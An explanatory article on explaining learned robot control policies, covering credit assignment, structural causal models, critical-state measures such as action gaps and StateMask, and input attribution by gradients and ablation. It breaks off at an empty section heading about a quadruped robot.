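# Explaining Learned Robot Control Policies by Time Step and State Variable

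## What does it mean for a moment or a state variable to matter to a robot's success?

A learned control policy is a function, usually a neural network, that takes what a robot measures at one instant and outputs the next motor command. Engineers train such policies mainly by reinforcement learning or imitation learning. In reinforcement learning, the robot tries out actions and receives a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the network to increase the total reward. In imitation learning, the network learns to copy an expert's actions from recorded demonstrations. Learned policies can now handle fast physical tasks. Ace, a table tennis robot that plays its rallies with a policy trained by reinforcement learning, won matches against seven ranked professionals between February and April 2026, according to Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026). Ace's policy has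 about 4.5 million weights, and nobody can tell by reading them why one stroke lands and another goes into the net. The field that works on this problem is called explainable reinforcement learning, although many of its methods also apply to policies trained by imitation.

### One ball, one episode

In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained a policy for a simpler table tennis robot in simulation. The robot is an arm with four joints and eight artificial muscles powered by compressed air. A ball gun fires a ball, and the arm has to return it to a target point on the opponent's side. Each attempt is called an episode. At every time step, the policy receives the state, which consists of the joint angles and velocities, the air pressure in each muscle, and the position and velocity of the ball. Each of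 these quantities is a state variable. The policy then outputs an action, which here is a change in the desired pressure of each muscle. The recorded states, actions and rewards of an episode make up its trajectory, or rollout.

The arm earns nothing until the end. If the racket meets the ball, usually between steps 90 and 100, the simulator follows the ball to its landing point and computes the reward from the distance $d$ between that point and the target:

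$$R = \max\left(1 - (d/3)^{3/4},\ -0.2\right)$$

A perfect shot scores 1, and a ball that lands one unit of distance away scores about 0.56. If the racket misses, the reward is minus the smallest distance that ever separated ball and racket. The return is the sum of all rewards in an episode, so here it equals that one final number. (The scale has a quirk. The worst hits score −0.2, so a narrow miss can outrank a wild return. Methods that explain the return explain this number, which is not quite the same thing as good table tennis.)

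Each step has 22 state variables, counting three coordinates each for the ball's position and velocity, and eight action values. By the time of contact, these add up to nearly 3,000 numbers, but there is only one score.

Those numbers also don't contribute to the score separately, because the policy and environment form a closed loop. A little extra pressure in one muscle at step 40 moves the arm, so the policy receives a different joint angle at step 41 and outputs a different command, which moves the arm again. The effect of step 40 spreads over the rest of the episode, so how much an action matters depends on what the policy does afterwards. The policy may correct the disturbance within a few steps, so that the return hardly changes, or the disturbance may grow until the racket arrives late.

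Reinforcement learning researchers call this difficulty the credit assignment problem. The problem, which goes back to a 1961 paper by Marvin Minsky, is how to distribute credit for a success among the many decisions that preceded it. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a toy problem in which an agent chooses between two actions in every state, but only the first choice affects whether it reaches the reward. A common measure of an action's influence is its action value $q^{\pi}(s,a)$, the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy $\pi$. Training algorithms estimate credit to improve a policy. Explaining a finished policy also requires estimating credit, but in a form that a person can read.

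"Why did the robot miss?" can be a question about which time steps mattered, which state variables mattered, or which values of those variables mattered. Suppose an analysis shows that the ten steps before contact decided the episode. We still don't know whether the angle of the main swinging joint or the height of the ball made the difference during those steps. If it was the joint angle, we also need to know whether the arm should have been further back or further forward. Correcting the stroke requires all three answers, and a method that gives one may not give the others.

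### Importance to the action and importance to the outcome

An explanation must also specify what a variable matters to. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) distinguishes three possibilities: the agent's behavior (the action it picks), the outcome (the return that follows), and predictions of that outcome, whether by the agent or by an observer. Its example is a self-driving car that navigates by road signs, each showing an arrow and a distance. Every move costs one point and arrival earns ten. At the first junction, the sign points right and shows ten miles. The car turns right, but the road to the left is equally long, so the return is 8 either way. At the second junction, the sign points left and shows two miles, and turning right leads off the map.

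Beechey and colleagues divide the credit with Shapley values, a rule from game theory that assigns each input its average contribution over all the orders in which one could reveal the inputs. For example, a car might follow the arrow on a sign if it can see one and otherwise turn at random. At the first junction, the arrow raises the probability of a right turn from 0.5 to 1, so it gets a credit of 0.5 for the action and 0 for the return. At the second junction, hiding the arrow would cut the expected return from 9 to 4, so the arrow gets credit for all 5 points. The distance on the sign gets no credit for actions or returns at either junction because the car never uses it. The distance would still help an observer forecast the return, which is lower ten miles out than two miles out.

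A variable can also affect the outcome without affecting the policy's action. In *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2022) discuss a policy that waters a field, where pests affect the crop yield but not how much water the policy applies. Ranking variables by their influence on the action would leave the pests out, while ranking them by their influence on the yield might put the pests first.

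*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) shows that Shapley values computed on a policy explain the agent's decisions, not its performance. Shapley values computed on a value function, which estimates the return, explain that estimate. Neither calculation identifies which inputs helped the agent succeed, but it is easy to present either one as if it did, and this has caused problems in the literature.

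Explanations also differ in scope. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sorts methods by whether they explain a single action, a sequence of interactions, or the whole policy. An explanation of one decision is usually called local, and an explanation of the whole policy is called global. An explanation of a whole episode falls between the two. Bekkemoen and Langseth (2023), in *ASAP*, argue that local explanations are not enough when actions have long-term consequences. Even in Cart Pole, a simple benchmark in which a cart balances a pole, an episode can last 500 steps, and a user must first work out which steps to examine. A correct explanation of one missed ball may be of little use for the next hundred, while a global explanation describes what usually matters and can miss a rare failure.

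### An episode as a causal model

To claim that a variable matters, and does not merely accompany success, one needs a model of what would happen if it changed. The standard tool is the structural causal model: a set of equations that gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. For the pressure $P$ in a muscle and the angle $Q$ of the joint that it moves, such a model could be

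$$\begin{aligned} P &:= f_P(U_P) \\ Q &:= f_Q(P, U_Q) \end{aligned}$$

The noise terms $U_P$ and $U_Q$ stand for everything outside the model. The sign $:=$ marks a one-way dependence, so changing the pressure $P$ changes the joint angle $Q$, but forcing the joint to a new angle would not change the pressure in this model.

An intervention is a change to one of the equations from outside. The textbook kind fixes a variable at a chosen value $v$ and discards whatever used to determine it:

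$$\begin{aligned} P &:= v \\ Q &:= f_Q(P, U_Q) \end{aligned}$$

The notation $do(P = v)$ means that an experimenter sets $P$ to $v$. This differs from observing that $P$ equals $v$, because an observed value gives information about the causes of $P$ and an imposed value does not.

A shift intervention is gentler. It adds an amount $i$ to the variable and keeps the original mechanism:

$$\begin{aligned} P &:= f_P(U_P) + i \\ Q &:= f_Q(P, U_Q) \end{aligned}$$

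An episode fits this scheme once one gives every variable a separate copy for each time step. The closed loop then unrolls into a chain that only runs forward:

$$\begin{aligned} A_t &:= \pi(S_t, V_t) + \delta A_t \\ S_{t+1} &:= g(S_t, A_t, U_{t+1}) \end{aligned}$$

Here $S_t$ is the state, $A_t$ is the action, $g$ describes the physics of the arm and ball, and $V_t$ and $U_{t+1}$ are noise. The rewards depend on the states and actions, and the return is the sum of the rewards. In an ordinary episode, the shift $\delta A_t$ is zero. At each step where they intervene, Kekić and colleagues draw the shift from a normal distribution with mean zero. They then record the resulting return.

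The choice of intervention matters because the policy is one of the equations. Fixing $A_t$ at a constant removes the policy's influence at that step, so the arm would make the same movement for a wide ball as for a central one. If we shift $A_t$ instead, the arm still reaches for the wide ball, but slightly differently. At later steps the policy responds to the new state as usual, so the change in return includes the effect of its corrections.

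Kekić and colleagues shift only actions, not states. This is sensible for a robot, since one can add pressure to a muscle but can't move a real ball sideways in midair. However, it limits the evidence, because the arm can't influence the ball before contact. Anything learned about the incoming ball from such data therefore comes from differences between launches, not from the interventions.

### Predicting a failure without causing it

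In the table tennis recordings, a variable can predict failure without helping to cause it. A hit ends the episode around step 95, while after a miss the episode continues until the ball drops below the table, typically after 125 to 135 steps. Kekić and colleagues need episodes of equal length, so they pad every record with zeros up to step 150. At step 120, the angle of any joint is therefore zero after a hit, but after a miss it is a real measurement and almost never exactly zero. This difference separates misses from hits nearly perfectly, but it is a result of how the episode went. The ball has already gone past by step 120, so shifting the joint then should leave the return practically unchanged.

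Other variables affect the outcome but do not help predict it. Beechey and colleagues give the example of tic-tac-toe between two perfect players. Every game ends in a draw, so no square helps predict the result. But an agent that could not see its opponent's two marks in a row would fail to block the third and lose.

In the padding example, only the analyst risks mistaking an effect for a cause, but a policy can also learn this mistake. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the classic example of a network that learns to drive from a human's recordings. Its camera image includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network can match the recordings closely by braking when the light is on. On the road it drives badly, because the light was an effect of the human's braking and nothing now switches it on in time.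 Switching the light on does, however, cause the trained network to brake. A faithful explanation of this policy must therefore list the light as important, even though an explanation of good driving must leave it out.

Robot arms can make the same error. *CIVIL* (2025) describes an arm learning to grasp a cup that may instead infer the cup's position from a bowl that stood near it in the demonstrations. The arm then fails when someone moves the bowl. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) gives newer examples, including general-purpose robot policies that tie their actions to the camera viewpoint and ignore the written instruction. Researchers disagree about the cause, and some attribute the failures to covariate shift, where the policy encounters situations that the expert's recordings do not cover. The paper considers the problem unsolved under either explanation.

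### Who uses such explanations

The most direct use of these explanations is debugging. Kekić and colleagues expect that knowing a policy's specific failure modes can guide further training and changes to its architecture. For this, an engineer needs to know which variable to change, at which time step and in which direction. A low average return doesn't provide that information.

People who must approve a robot for use want to know in which situations its policy fails, and whether it succeeds elsewhere for reasons that will still hold after deployment. Beechey and colleagues, for example, ask whether a human operator should entrust a nuclear fusion reactor to an agent whose decisions the operator cannot understand. A persuasive account of one good episode would not settle that question.

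Explanations also bear on the choice of sensors, because extra information can make a robot perform worse. De Haan and colleagues report results from another group that trained two networks by imitation in a driving simulator, identical except that one also received the car's recent path as input. That network fitted held-out recordings better but drove worse, averaging 6.49 collisions against 3.38 for the other and needing 2.94 interventions against 1.30.

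## How can the time steps that decide an episode be found?

Many training algorithms estimate the action value $q^{\pi}(s,a)$ of each available action, and these estimates can help identify which time steps matter. If all actions in a state have about the same value, the robot's choice there hardly matters. It matters much more when one action has a high value and the others have low ones, because a mistake then greatly reduces the expected return. An engineer can use these estimates to score every time step of an old recording without running the robot again.

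### Gaps between action values

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, used this idea to help people supervise robots. A passenger can't review what a self-driving car would do in every situation, but can look at a few situations where the choice of action matters a great deal. They call a state critical if

$$q_{\text{best}}(s) - q_{\text{mean}}(s) > t$$

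where $q_{\text{best}}(s)$ is the highest action value in state $s$, $q_{\text{mean}}(s)$ is the average over all available actions, and $t$ is a threshold. The left-hand side is the return that the robot would expect to lose by picking one action at random instead of the best one.

Suppose a state has three actions with values 10, 9.8 and 10.1. Their average is about 9.97, so the gap between the highest value and the average is about 0.13. In a second state, with values 10, 0 and 1, the average is about 3.67 and the gap is about 6.3. A threshold of 1 would mark only the second state as critical.

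There are other ways to measure the gap. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, select clips of a Pac-Man player to show to people, and they subtract the worst action value instead of the average. The "action gap" subtracts the second-best value. These measures can disagree sharply:

| Action values in the state | Best minus second best | Best minus average | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 9.8, 10.1 | 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.3 |
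| 10, 0, 1 | 9 | 6.3 | 10 |
| 10, 10, 0 | 0 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 99 actions worth 10, one worth 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 10 |

If three actions have values 10, 10 and 0, the action gap is zero because two are equally good, even though the third is disastrous. The best-minus-worst measure gives 10 here, but it also gives 10 when only one action in a hundred is bad. Amir and Amir acknowledge that their measure may not make sense when there are many possible actions, because an agent would never consider the worst one.

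Robots have many possible actions. The table tennis arm outputs eight pressure changes at every step, each from a continuous range. Huang and colleagues suggest dividing such ranges into discrete levels, but even three levels per muscle would give $3^8 = 6{,}561$ combinations. At almost any moment, some of these are probably terrible. Averaging over them is safer than taking the worst, but the average still includes many commands that no sensible controller would issue.

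Jacq, Ferret and colleagues (2022), in *Lazy-MDPs*, make the point of comparison explicit. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task. They add one extra action to it, the lazy action, which leaves the step to a default policy $\bar{\pi}$. Every other action costs a penalty $\eta$. The lazy-gap is the difference between the best action value and the value that the default policy would get on average:

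$$G(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\bar{\pi}}\left[Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here $Q$ includes the penalties the agent will incur later. Jacq and colleagues prove that the best strategy is to take control exactly where this gap exceeds $\eta$. If the default policy picks each action with equal probability, the gap has the same form as the one Huang and colleagues use.

Which time steps count as critical depends on the default policy. In one test, an agent has to cross three rivers by bridge. It loses 100 points if it falls into the water and gains one point at the goal. The default policy acts perfectly on land and randomly on the bridges, so the lazy-gap is zero everywhere except on the bridges. With a default that also acts randomly on land, steps next to the water would presumably be critical too. In later methods as well, whether a step is critical depends on the alternative it is compared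 with.

In another test, the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a treasure. The lazy-gap picked out taking the key, passing through the doors and reaching the treasure. The action gap gave similar weight to every state along the best route, while the best-minus-worst measure mostly reflected how close the treasure was. In the Atari game Bowling, the lazy agent chose its actions while aiming and acted randomly in the remaining steps, since its actions could not affect a ball already rolling.

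However, Jacq and colleagues trained these lazy agents as new policies on the modified task. The moments when the agents take control give information about bowling, but not necessarily about an existing bowling controller. Explaining an existing controller requires computing the gap from its own action values.

Huang and colleagues also tried a measure that does not require action values. If a policy outputs a probability distribution over actions, a state can be called critical when that distribution has low entropy, meaning that the policy concentrates probability on a few actions. This only works if training encourages randomness wherever it is harmless. Otherwise, the policy may become nearly deterministic everywhere, and every state looks critical. Huang and colleagues therefore trained their policies with Soft Actor-Critic, which adds an entropy bonus to the reward. Even then, action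 values proved more reliable, because a policy can collect the bonus through quirks of the environment. For example, if the simulator clips commands to a maximum, a policy can vary its output widely above that maximum without changing what the robot does.

Gaps and entropies both depend on what the policy or its value estimate has learned, which may be wrong. A car that has never learned to stop at red lights may assign similar values to braking and driving on, so the red light won't appear among its critical states. Huang and colleagues consider this useful, since a supervisor who notices the omission can refuse to use the car. It is a serious flaw for an engineer investigating a crash, though, because the list may leave out the moment that caused it. Amir and Amir also warn that poorly trained agents may not recognize the states that people consider important.

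### Why value estimates separate neighboring steps poorly

Even a good value estimate may not identify the time step that decides an episode. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out in *StateMask* that value functions tend to output similar values for consecutive states, which makes the steps hard to tell apart.

Some of this smoothness follows from the definition of value. Most training algorithms discount future rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per step, often 0.99. Suppose a table tennis stroke is certain to earn a reward of 1 at the end and nothing before. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $k$ steps to go, the value of the state is $0.99^k$, which is 0.605 fifty steps before the end and 0.611 one step later. The value rises by about 1% per step whether or not the arm is doing anything important, so ranking these steps by value only sorts them by time.

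Subtracting one action value from another removes this trend, but the resulting gap reflects only a single-step deviation. The action value $q^{\pi}(s,a)$ assumes that the policy resumes control after action $a$, so it can correct the deviation. In a fast control loop, one odd command may barely move the arm, so the true gap could be smaller than the error of the network that estimates it. Ten odd commands in a row might still make the racket miss the ball, but no single-step gap would show this.

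Cheng and colleagues test a baseline called Value-max, which ranks states by their value $V(s)$. They attribute it to Huang and colleagues and to Amir and Amir, but both of those papers rank states by differences between actions. A state can have a high value because success is already certain and no action matters. Poor results for Value-max are therefore weak evidence against the original definitions. The lazy-gap, which Cheng and colleagues test separately, represents those definitions more fairly.

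### Fitting a model from recordings to the return

Another approach fits a new model to recorded episodes instead of using the policy's own value estimates. *EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) predicts the final reward from the whole episode and derives the importance of each time step from the fitted model. The model is based on a Gaussian process, which predicts the outcome of a new case from the outcomes of similar known cases. A function called a kernel defines similarity, and Guo and colleagues designed one for this purpose. They tested EDGE on Atari games and on games in the physics simulator MuJoCo. According to Cheng and colleagues, the model has too little capacity for agents that produce long episodes, which is a drawback for robots that act over hundreds of steps.

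The Deep State Identifier, which Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos*, needs even less information. It works from video frames and returns, without any record of the actions. One network, the predictor $\mathcal{G}$, learns to predict the return $y$ from the video $\mathbf{s}$. A detector network then gives each frame a weight between 0 and 1. Multiplying each frame by its weight fades out the frames with low weights. For one episode with weights $\mathbf{m}$, training the detector means minimizing

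$$\lambda_s\, \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{G}(\mathbf{s}\circ\mathbf{m}),\, y\big) + \lambda_r \lVert \mathbf{m} \rVert_1 - \lambda_v\, \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{G}(\mathbf{s}\circ(1-\mathbf{m})),\, y\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the prediction error, $\circ$ means multiplying frame by frame, and the three $\lambda$ factors balance the terms. The $\lambda_s$ term keeps the prediction accurate when only the highly weighted frames remain visible. The $\lambda_r$ term adds up the weights, which keeps the selection small. The $\lambda_v$ term rewards the detector if the prediction fails without the selected frames. Without this last term, the detector may drop useful frames to keep the selection small. When Liu and colleagues left the term out in a grid world with a key and a locked door, training became unstable.

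The detector needs only video, so one could apply it to footage of a robot whose software is inaccessible. But its results depend on how the predictor responds to videos with missing frames, and the predictor was trained on complete ones. Running the environment can't provide the true return of such a video, because no real episode skips half its frames, so Liu and colleagues rely on the predictor to generalize.

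A more basic problem is that EDGE and the Deep State Identifier search for the steps that best predict the return, which need not be the steps that cause it, as with the padded table tennis records. In Kick-And-Defend, a simulated penalty shootout between two humanoid robots, the frames in which the ball flies towards the goal predict the return very well, but the kicker can no longer influence the ball by then.

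### StateMask: replacing actions while preserving the return

StateMask looks for the steps that affect the return, and it finds them by intervening. It requires no access to the policy's weights or value function, but it must be able to query the policy for actions and run many new episodes. The procedure is as follows:

1. Freeze the policy that needs explaining, and treat it as part of the environment.
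2. At every time step, feed the current state to a second network, the mask network, which outputs the probability of replacing the policy's action.
3. Draw 0 or 1 with that probability. If the result is 0, execute the policy's action. If it is 1, execute a different action, drawn uniformly at random.
4. Train the mask network by reinforcement learning to replace many actions while keeping the average return where it was.
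5. After training, read the steps with a low replacement probability as the critical ones.

In the video game Pong, for example, random paddle movements do no harm just after the player hits the ball towards the opponent, but they would lose the point just before the ball comes back. A well-trained mask network therefore randomizes the paddle while the ball is moving away and lets the policy control it as the ball approaches, as Cheng and colleagues observed.

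Let $\eta(\bar{\pi})$ be the expected return of the original policy and $\eta(\tilde{\pi}_\theta)$ the expected return when a mask network with weights $\theta$ replaces some of its actions. The objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \left|\eta(\tilde{\pi}_\theta) - \eta(\bar{\pi})\right| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[m_t] \geq c$$

where $m_t$ is 1 if the mask replaces the action at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. The sparsity constraint $\mathbb{E}[m_t] \geq c$ requires a minimum share of replacements. Without it, a mask that never replaces anything would preserve the return perfectly and explain nothing. In practice, Cheng and colleagues turn the constraint into a bonus: a weight $w$ times the average replacement probability.

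The absolute value makes training awkward. If each round simply pushes the masked return up when it is too low and down when it is too high, the push is equally strong however small the remaining difference is. A masked return just below the target can then jump above it, the next update pushes it back down, and training may keep oscillating.

To prevent this, Cheng and colleagues derive a range in which the new return must lie. If the masked return is currently $\eta_{\text{old}}$, the next one is no further from the target as long as

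$$\eta_{\text{old}} \leq \eta_{\text{new}} \leq 2\eta(\bar{\pi}) - \eta_{\text{old}}$$

For a target of 0.9 and a current return of 0.8, the new return may be anything from 0.8 to 1.0. The algorithm therefore raises the masked return but penalizes estimates above the upper limit. The penalty grows until it reverses the direction of the update. The algorithm also restricts how much the mask network can change at once, because the estimate of the new return is reliable only for small changes.

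In theory, this guarantees that the difference never grows, provided the masked return starts at or below the target. Otherwise, no value satisfies both inequalities. The code also replaces a strict bound on each change with an average one, because the strict version would make training extremely slow. In practice, the difference shrank steadily in all ten tasks that Cheng and colleagues tried.

### How well the mask preserves the return

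For each task, Cheng and colleagues compared the average return over 500 episodes with and without the mask, and they did this three times. The relative error is the difference divided by the size of the original return:

| Task | Type | Weight $w$ of the sparsity bonus | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | simulated physical control | 0 | 0.00% |
| Pendulum | simulated physical control | 0 | 5.56% |
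| You-Shall-Not-Pass | simulated humanoid robots | 0 | 2.58% |
| Kick-And-Defend | simulated humanoid robots | 0 | 7.78% |
| Pong | video game | 0.0001 | 0.89% |
| StarCraft II | video game | 0 | 0.40% |
| Connect 4 | board game | 0.001 | 2.09% |
| Tic-Tac-Toe | board game | 0.00001 | 6.43% |
| Breakthrough | board game | 0.001 | 11.02% |
| DouDizhu | card game | 0.001 | 14.98% |

The mean error is 5.17% and the maximum is 14.98%. Six of the ten tasks are ordinary video, board or card games, and none involves a physical robot.

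The errors are weaker evidence than they seem because the sparsity bonus had a weight of zero in five tasks, including all four with simulated physics (see the column for $w$). In those tasks, the training objective did not reward the mask for replacing actions. A useful mask would achieve the perfect score on CartPole, but so would a mask that never intervened, so telling them apart also requires knowing how many actions the mask replaced. Cheng and colleagues report this share for different values of $w$ in Pong and You-Shall-Not-Pass, where a larger bonus led to more replacements. The choice of $w$ made little difference to the results of their fidelity test, which randomizes the supposedly critical steps and measures how much the return changes.

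The steps that StateMask picked out in the physical tasks are at least plausible. In Kick-And-Defend, they were when the kicker shoots. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, where one humanoid tries to run past another, they were when the runner escapes the blocker. In CartPole, they were when the pole leans far to one side, and in the pendulum task, they were when the pendulum is close to upright and the controller has to apply torque carefully.

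Cheng and colleagues found that training the mask to maximize the return, instead of keeping it unchanged, increased the relative error in all four games they tested with weaker agents, some of them only half trained. In Breakthrough, the error rose from 12.89% to 28.57%. When an agent blunders, a random move is often better than the agent's own, so a mask that maximizes the return will replace the blunder, and the explanation will list the step as unimportant. A mask that keeps the return unchanged must leave in place the mistakes that made the agent lose, which are the steps that matter most to anyone who wants to know why a robot fails.

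### What random replacements can miss

A random action is a harsher intervention for a humanoid than in Pong, where the worst it can do is move the paddle the wrong way for a moment. For a humanoid with 17 continuous action values, a uniformly random command may be unlike anything the policy ever outputs. If the robot then falls, we learn that it can't tolerate such an unusual command at that step, but not whether the policy's exact choice mattered, since a slightly different command might have worked equally well. The shift interventions of Kekić and colleagues provide a narrower test because they keep the policy's action and add a limited disturbance to it.

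Random commands can also be too mild. If a mask replaces twenty consecutive commands with independent random ones, their effects on a heavy arm may largely cancel out. The steps then look unimportant, even though a steady push in one direction during them could have ruined the stroke.

On a real robot, random commands can damage the machine or injure people. Cheng and colleagues accept that the method may be infeasible in safety-critical settings and suggest using a simulator instead. But then the explanation describes what matters in the simulator, and the real robot may behave differently, especially when it touches objects.

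A mask can miss important steps when their effects cancel out. Suppose that randomizing the action at step 40 raises the expected return by 0.3, because the policy makes a mistake there, and that randomizing step 60 lowers it by 0.3. A mask that randomizes both actions leaves the expected return unchanged, so it would mark both steps as unimportant. Cheng and colleagues name this as a limitation. Effects can also cancel out across episodes, because the objective only compares averages. For example, a mask might turn some wins into losses and an equal number of losses into wins.

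Several steps may also matter only jointly. For example, a robot might get two chances to grasp a cup, at steps 40 and 60, and need only one. Randomizing either step alone wouldn't change the outcome, so testing steps one at a time would make both look unimportant. StateMask considers combinations, but it can randomize one of the two steps as long as it protects the other, and which one it protects may depend on chance during training. If it protects step 60, a reader would conclude that the robot succeeds because of that step, when step 40 would have done just as well. Shapley values would give each step half the credit, but computing them exactly requires testing every combination of steps, and an episode with 100 steps has about $10^{30}$ combinations.

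Random sampling of combinations is a compromise. In *Ranking Policy Decisions* (2021), Pouget, Chockler and colleagues adapt spectrum-based fault localization, a technique from software testing. A programmer runs many tests, records which lines of code each test executes, and suspects the lines that appear mostly in failed tests. For a policy, Pouget and colleagues replace the action with a simple default in a randomly chosen set of states, record whether the episode succeeds, and repeat this many times. They then rank the states by a statistical score of how strongly replacing the action in each state is associated with failure.

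The cup example shows why this helps. Suppose each step has a 50% chance of replacement and a replaced grasp always fails. The robot then drops the cup only if both grasps are replaced, which happens in a quarter of the runs. Half of the runs with a replacement at step 40 fail, and none of the others do. The same is true of step 60. For a step that has no effect, the failure rate is 25% whether or not it is replaced, so the two grasps rank highest. If there were ten chances to grasp instead of two, however, only about one run in a thousand would fail, and finding the pattern would take a very large number of runs. Effects can also still cancel under random sampling, because a step that helps in some episodes and harms in others can have an average effect of zero.

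### MAGIC-MASK and tasks with several agents

These methods all date from 2018 to 2023, and later work has extended them. *MAGIC-MASK* (Maliha and Hougen, 2025) adapts StateMask to tasks with several agents. Each agent has its own mask network, which is trained alongside the policy instead of after it. The agents also share lists of the states where their masks randomized actions, so that they can use later rollouts for states the group has explored less.

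This changes what the mask explains. StateMask leaves a finished policy untouched, whereas MAGIC-MASK's masking and sharing also influence how the policies develop. In Pong, its agents ended with an average reward of 22.5, against 19.8 for agents trained with StateMask. That may be welcome, but it means that the two explanations describe different policies. Randomizing the steps that MAGIC-MASK selected cost its agents 15% to 16% of their reward, compared with about 12% for StateMask. Some of this difference could come from the policies and not from a better choice of steps. (The paper's text describes the result as the "smallest degradation", although its table shows the largest, and a large drop is the desired result in this test.)

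The mask's loss function is also puzzling, because its main term pushes the mask network's average output towards 0.5, which the network could achieve by outputting 0.5 for every state. The training procedure adds a term for preserving the reward, so identifying critical steps must depend heavily on that term. Maliha and Hougen tested the method on Connect 4, Pong, DouDizhu, simulated highway driving and simulated football. It has not yet been shown to find the decisive steps of a robot's movement.

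### Learned progress measures in vision-language-action models

Some of the newest robot policies output an estimate of success, which can be used, as in older methods, to judge which time steps matter. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions, usually in chunks that cover many time steps. *Potential-Guided Flow Matching for Vision-Language-Action Policy Improvement* (Mei, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLA called ForesightFlow. Alongside each action, it generates a score between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely that part of the movement is to belong to a successful attempt.

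The scores come from labels rather than interventions. For each task, Mei and colleagues collected 200 expert demonstrations and 100 attempts by an existing policy, and labeled the stages of every attempt. A chunk of actions gets the label 1 if the robot completed the corresponding stage, and 0 otherwise. A good grasp therefore counts as a success even if the robot later drops the object, whereas the final return alone would not show that the grasp succeeded.

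Mei and colleagues give successes and failures equal weight when they train the scores. To improve the actions, they instead give more weight to those that turned out better than expected. If they weighted the scores that way too, the model would learn little from failed attempts and become overconfident, a problem they call value hallucination.

When the robot has to act, ForesightFlow generates several candidate chunks and executes the one with the highest average score. In five simulated household tasks, this raised the average success rate from 34.6% with one candidate to 39.6% with five. On a real two-armed robot, the model succeeded in 35.4% of attempts, compared with 24.6% for a policy that imitated only successful attempts and 32.6% for one with a separate value network. The scores are therefore useful for predicting which actions will work.

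These scores give a coarser explanation than a ranking of time steps. Every step in a chunk receives the same training label, so a falling score can show that the grasp went wrong but may not show at which step. The score may also fall only once the cup is visibly slipping, several steps after the command that loosened the grip.

The spread of scores among the candidates might be more informative than their level. The choice among five candidates probably matters little if they all score about 0.9, but it may matter a lot if their scores range from 0.2 to 0.9. The best score minus the average would then be a value gap whose default is the policy's own range of behavior rather than random actions. Mei and colleagues use the scores to choose actions and do not test whether a wide spread marks a decisive moment. One could check this in simulation by executing a low-scoring candidate at such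 a moment, letting the policy continue as usual, and comparing the returns.

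## How can the state variables that matter be ranked?

Even after an engineer finds the critical time steps, any of the 22 state variables at each step could have caused a bad command from the table tennis policy. The ranking method that takes the least work is to calculate how much the policy's action changes when one input changes. This requires only the policy network and a recorded state, so the engineer doesn't need to run new episodes.

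### Gradients and integrated gradients

Let $F(x)$ be one of the policy's outputs, such as a pressure command, and let $x_i$ be one of its inputs. The gradient $\partial F/\partial x_i$ is the change in the output per unit change in that input, with the other inputs held fixed. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes weight updates during training, can also compute this gradient for every input in one pass.

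Gradients depend on the units of each input. A command that rises by 0.5 per radian of joint angle rises by only 0.009 per degree, so the joint looks 57 times less important if the software records degrees. A fair comparison requires rescaling each input by its typical range.

A gradient also covers only tiny changes. Take a motor command with an upper limit of 4:

$$F(x_1, x_2) = \min(2x_1 + x_2,\ 4)$$

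At $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 2$, the sum is 8, so the command is at its limit. A small change in either input doesn't change the command, so both gradients are zero. But the inputs did contribute to the command, since it would be 0 if both were 0.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, avoid this problem by averaging the gradient along a straight line. The line starts at a reference input $x'$, called the baseline, and ends at the actual input $x$:

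$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, let the baseline be $(0, 0)$. A fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line, the inputs are $3\alpha$ and $2\alpha$, and the sum is $8\alpha$, which reaches the limit halfway along. The gradients are therefore 2 and 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half, so they average 1 and 0.5. Multiplying by the distances from the baseline, 3 and 2, gives $x_1$ a credit of 3 and $x_2$ a credit of 1. The credits add up to 4, the difference between the actual command and the baseline command. This equality holds in general and follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus.

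The choice of baseline can change the ranking. With a baseline of $(0, 2)$, the baseline command is 2 and the sum along the line is $2 + 6\alpha$, which reaches the limit a third of the way along. Now $x_1$ gets a credit of 2 and $x_2$ gets none, because it doesn't differ from its baseline. Integrated gradients divide up the difference between the actual command and the baseline command, so someone has to choose a baseline, and for many robot measurements there is no obvious choice.

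Researchers call these scores saliency values and a picture of them a saliency map. Each score applies to one recorded state, whereas variance-based sensitivity analysis varies the inputs over their whole range.

### Removing an input

Ablation means taking an input away and measuring how much worse the robot performs. An engineer can do this in two ways. One is to keep the trained policy, replace the input with a constant, and run the robot again. A drop in the return shows that this policy relied on the input, although the network may also fail because it never encountered such a constant during training. The other way is to train a new policy without the input. If the new policy does equally well, the task doesn't require that input, but the old policy may still have depended on it.

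Ranking 64 inputs one by one through retraining would mean training 64 more policies, which takes time. The score can even go up without an input. For example, the driving network from de Haan and colleagues had fewer collisions without the record of its recent path. Gradients take much less computation, so an attractive procedure is to rank the inputs with gradients and then check the ranking with a few retrained policies.

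### Nine groups of inputs on a quadruped robot

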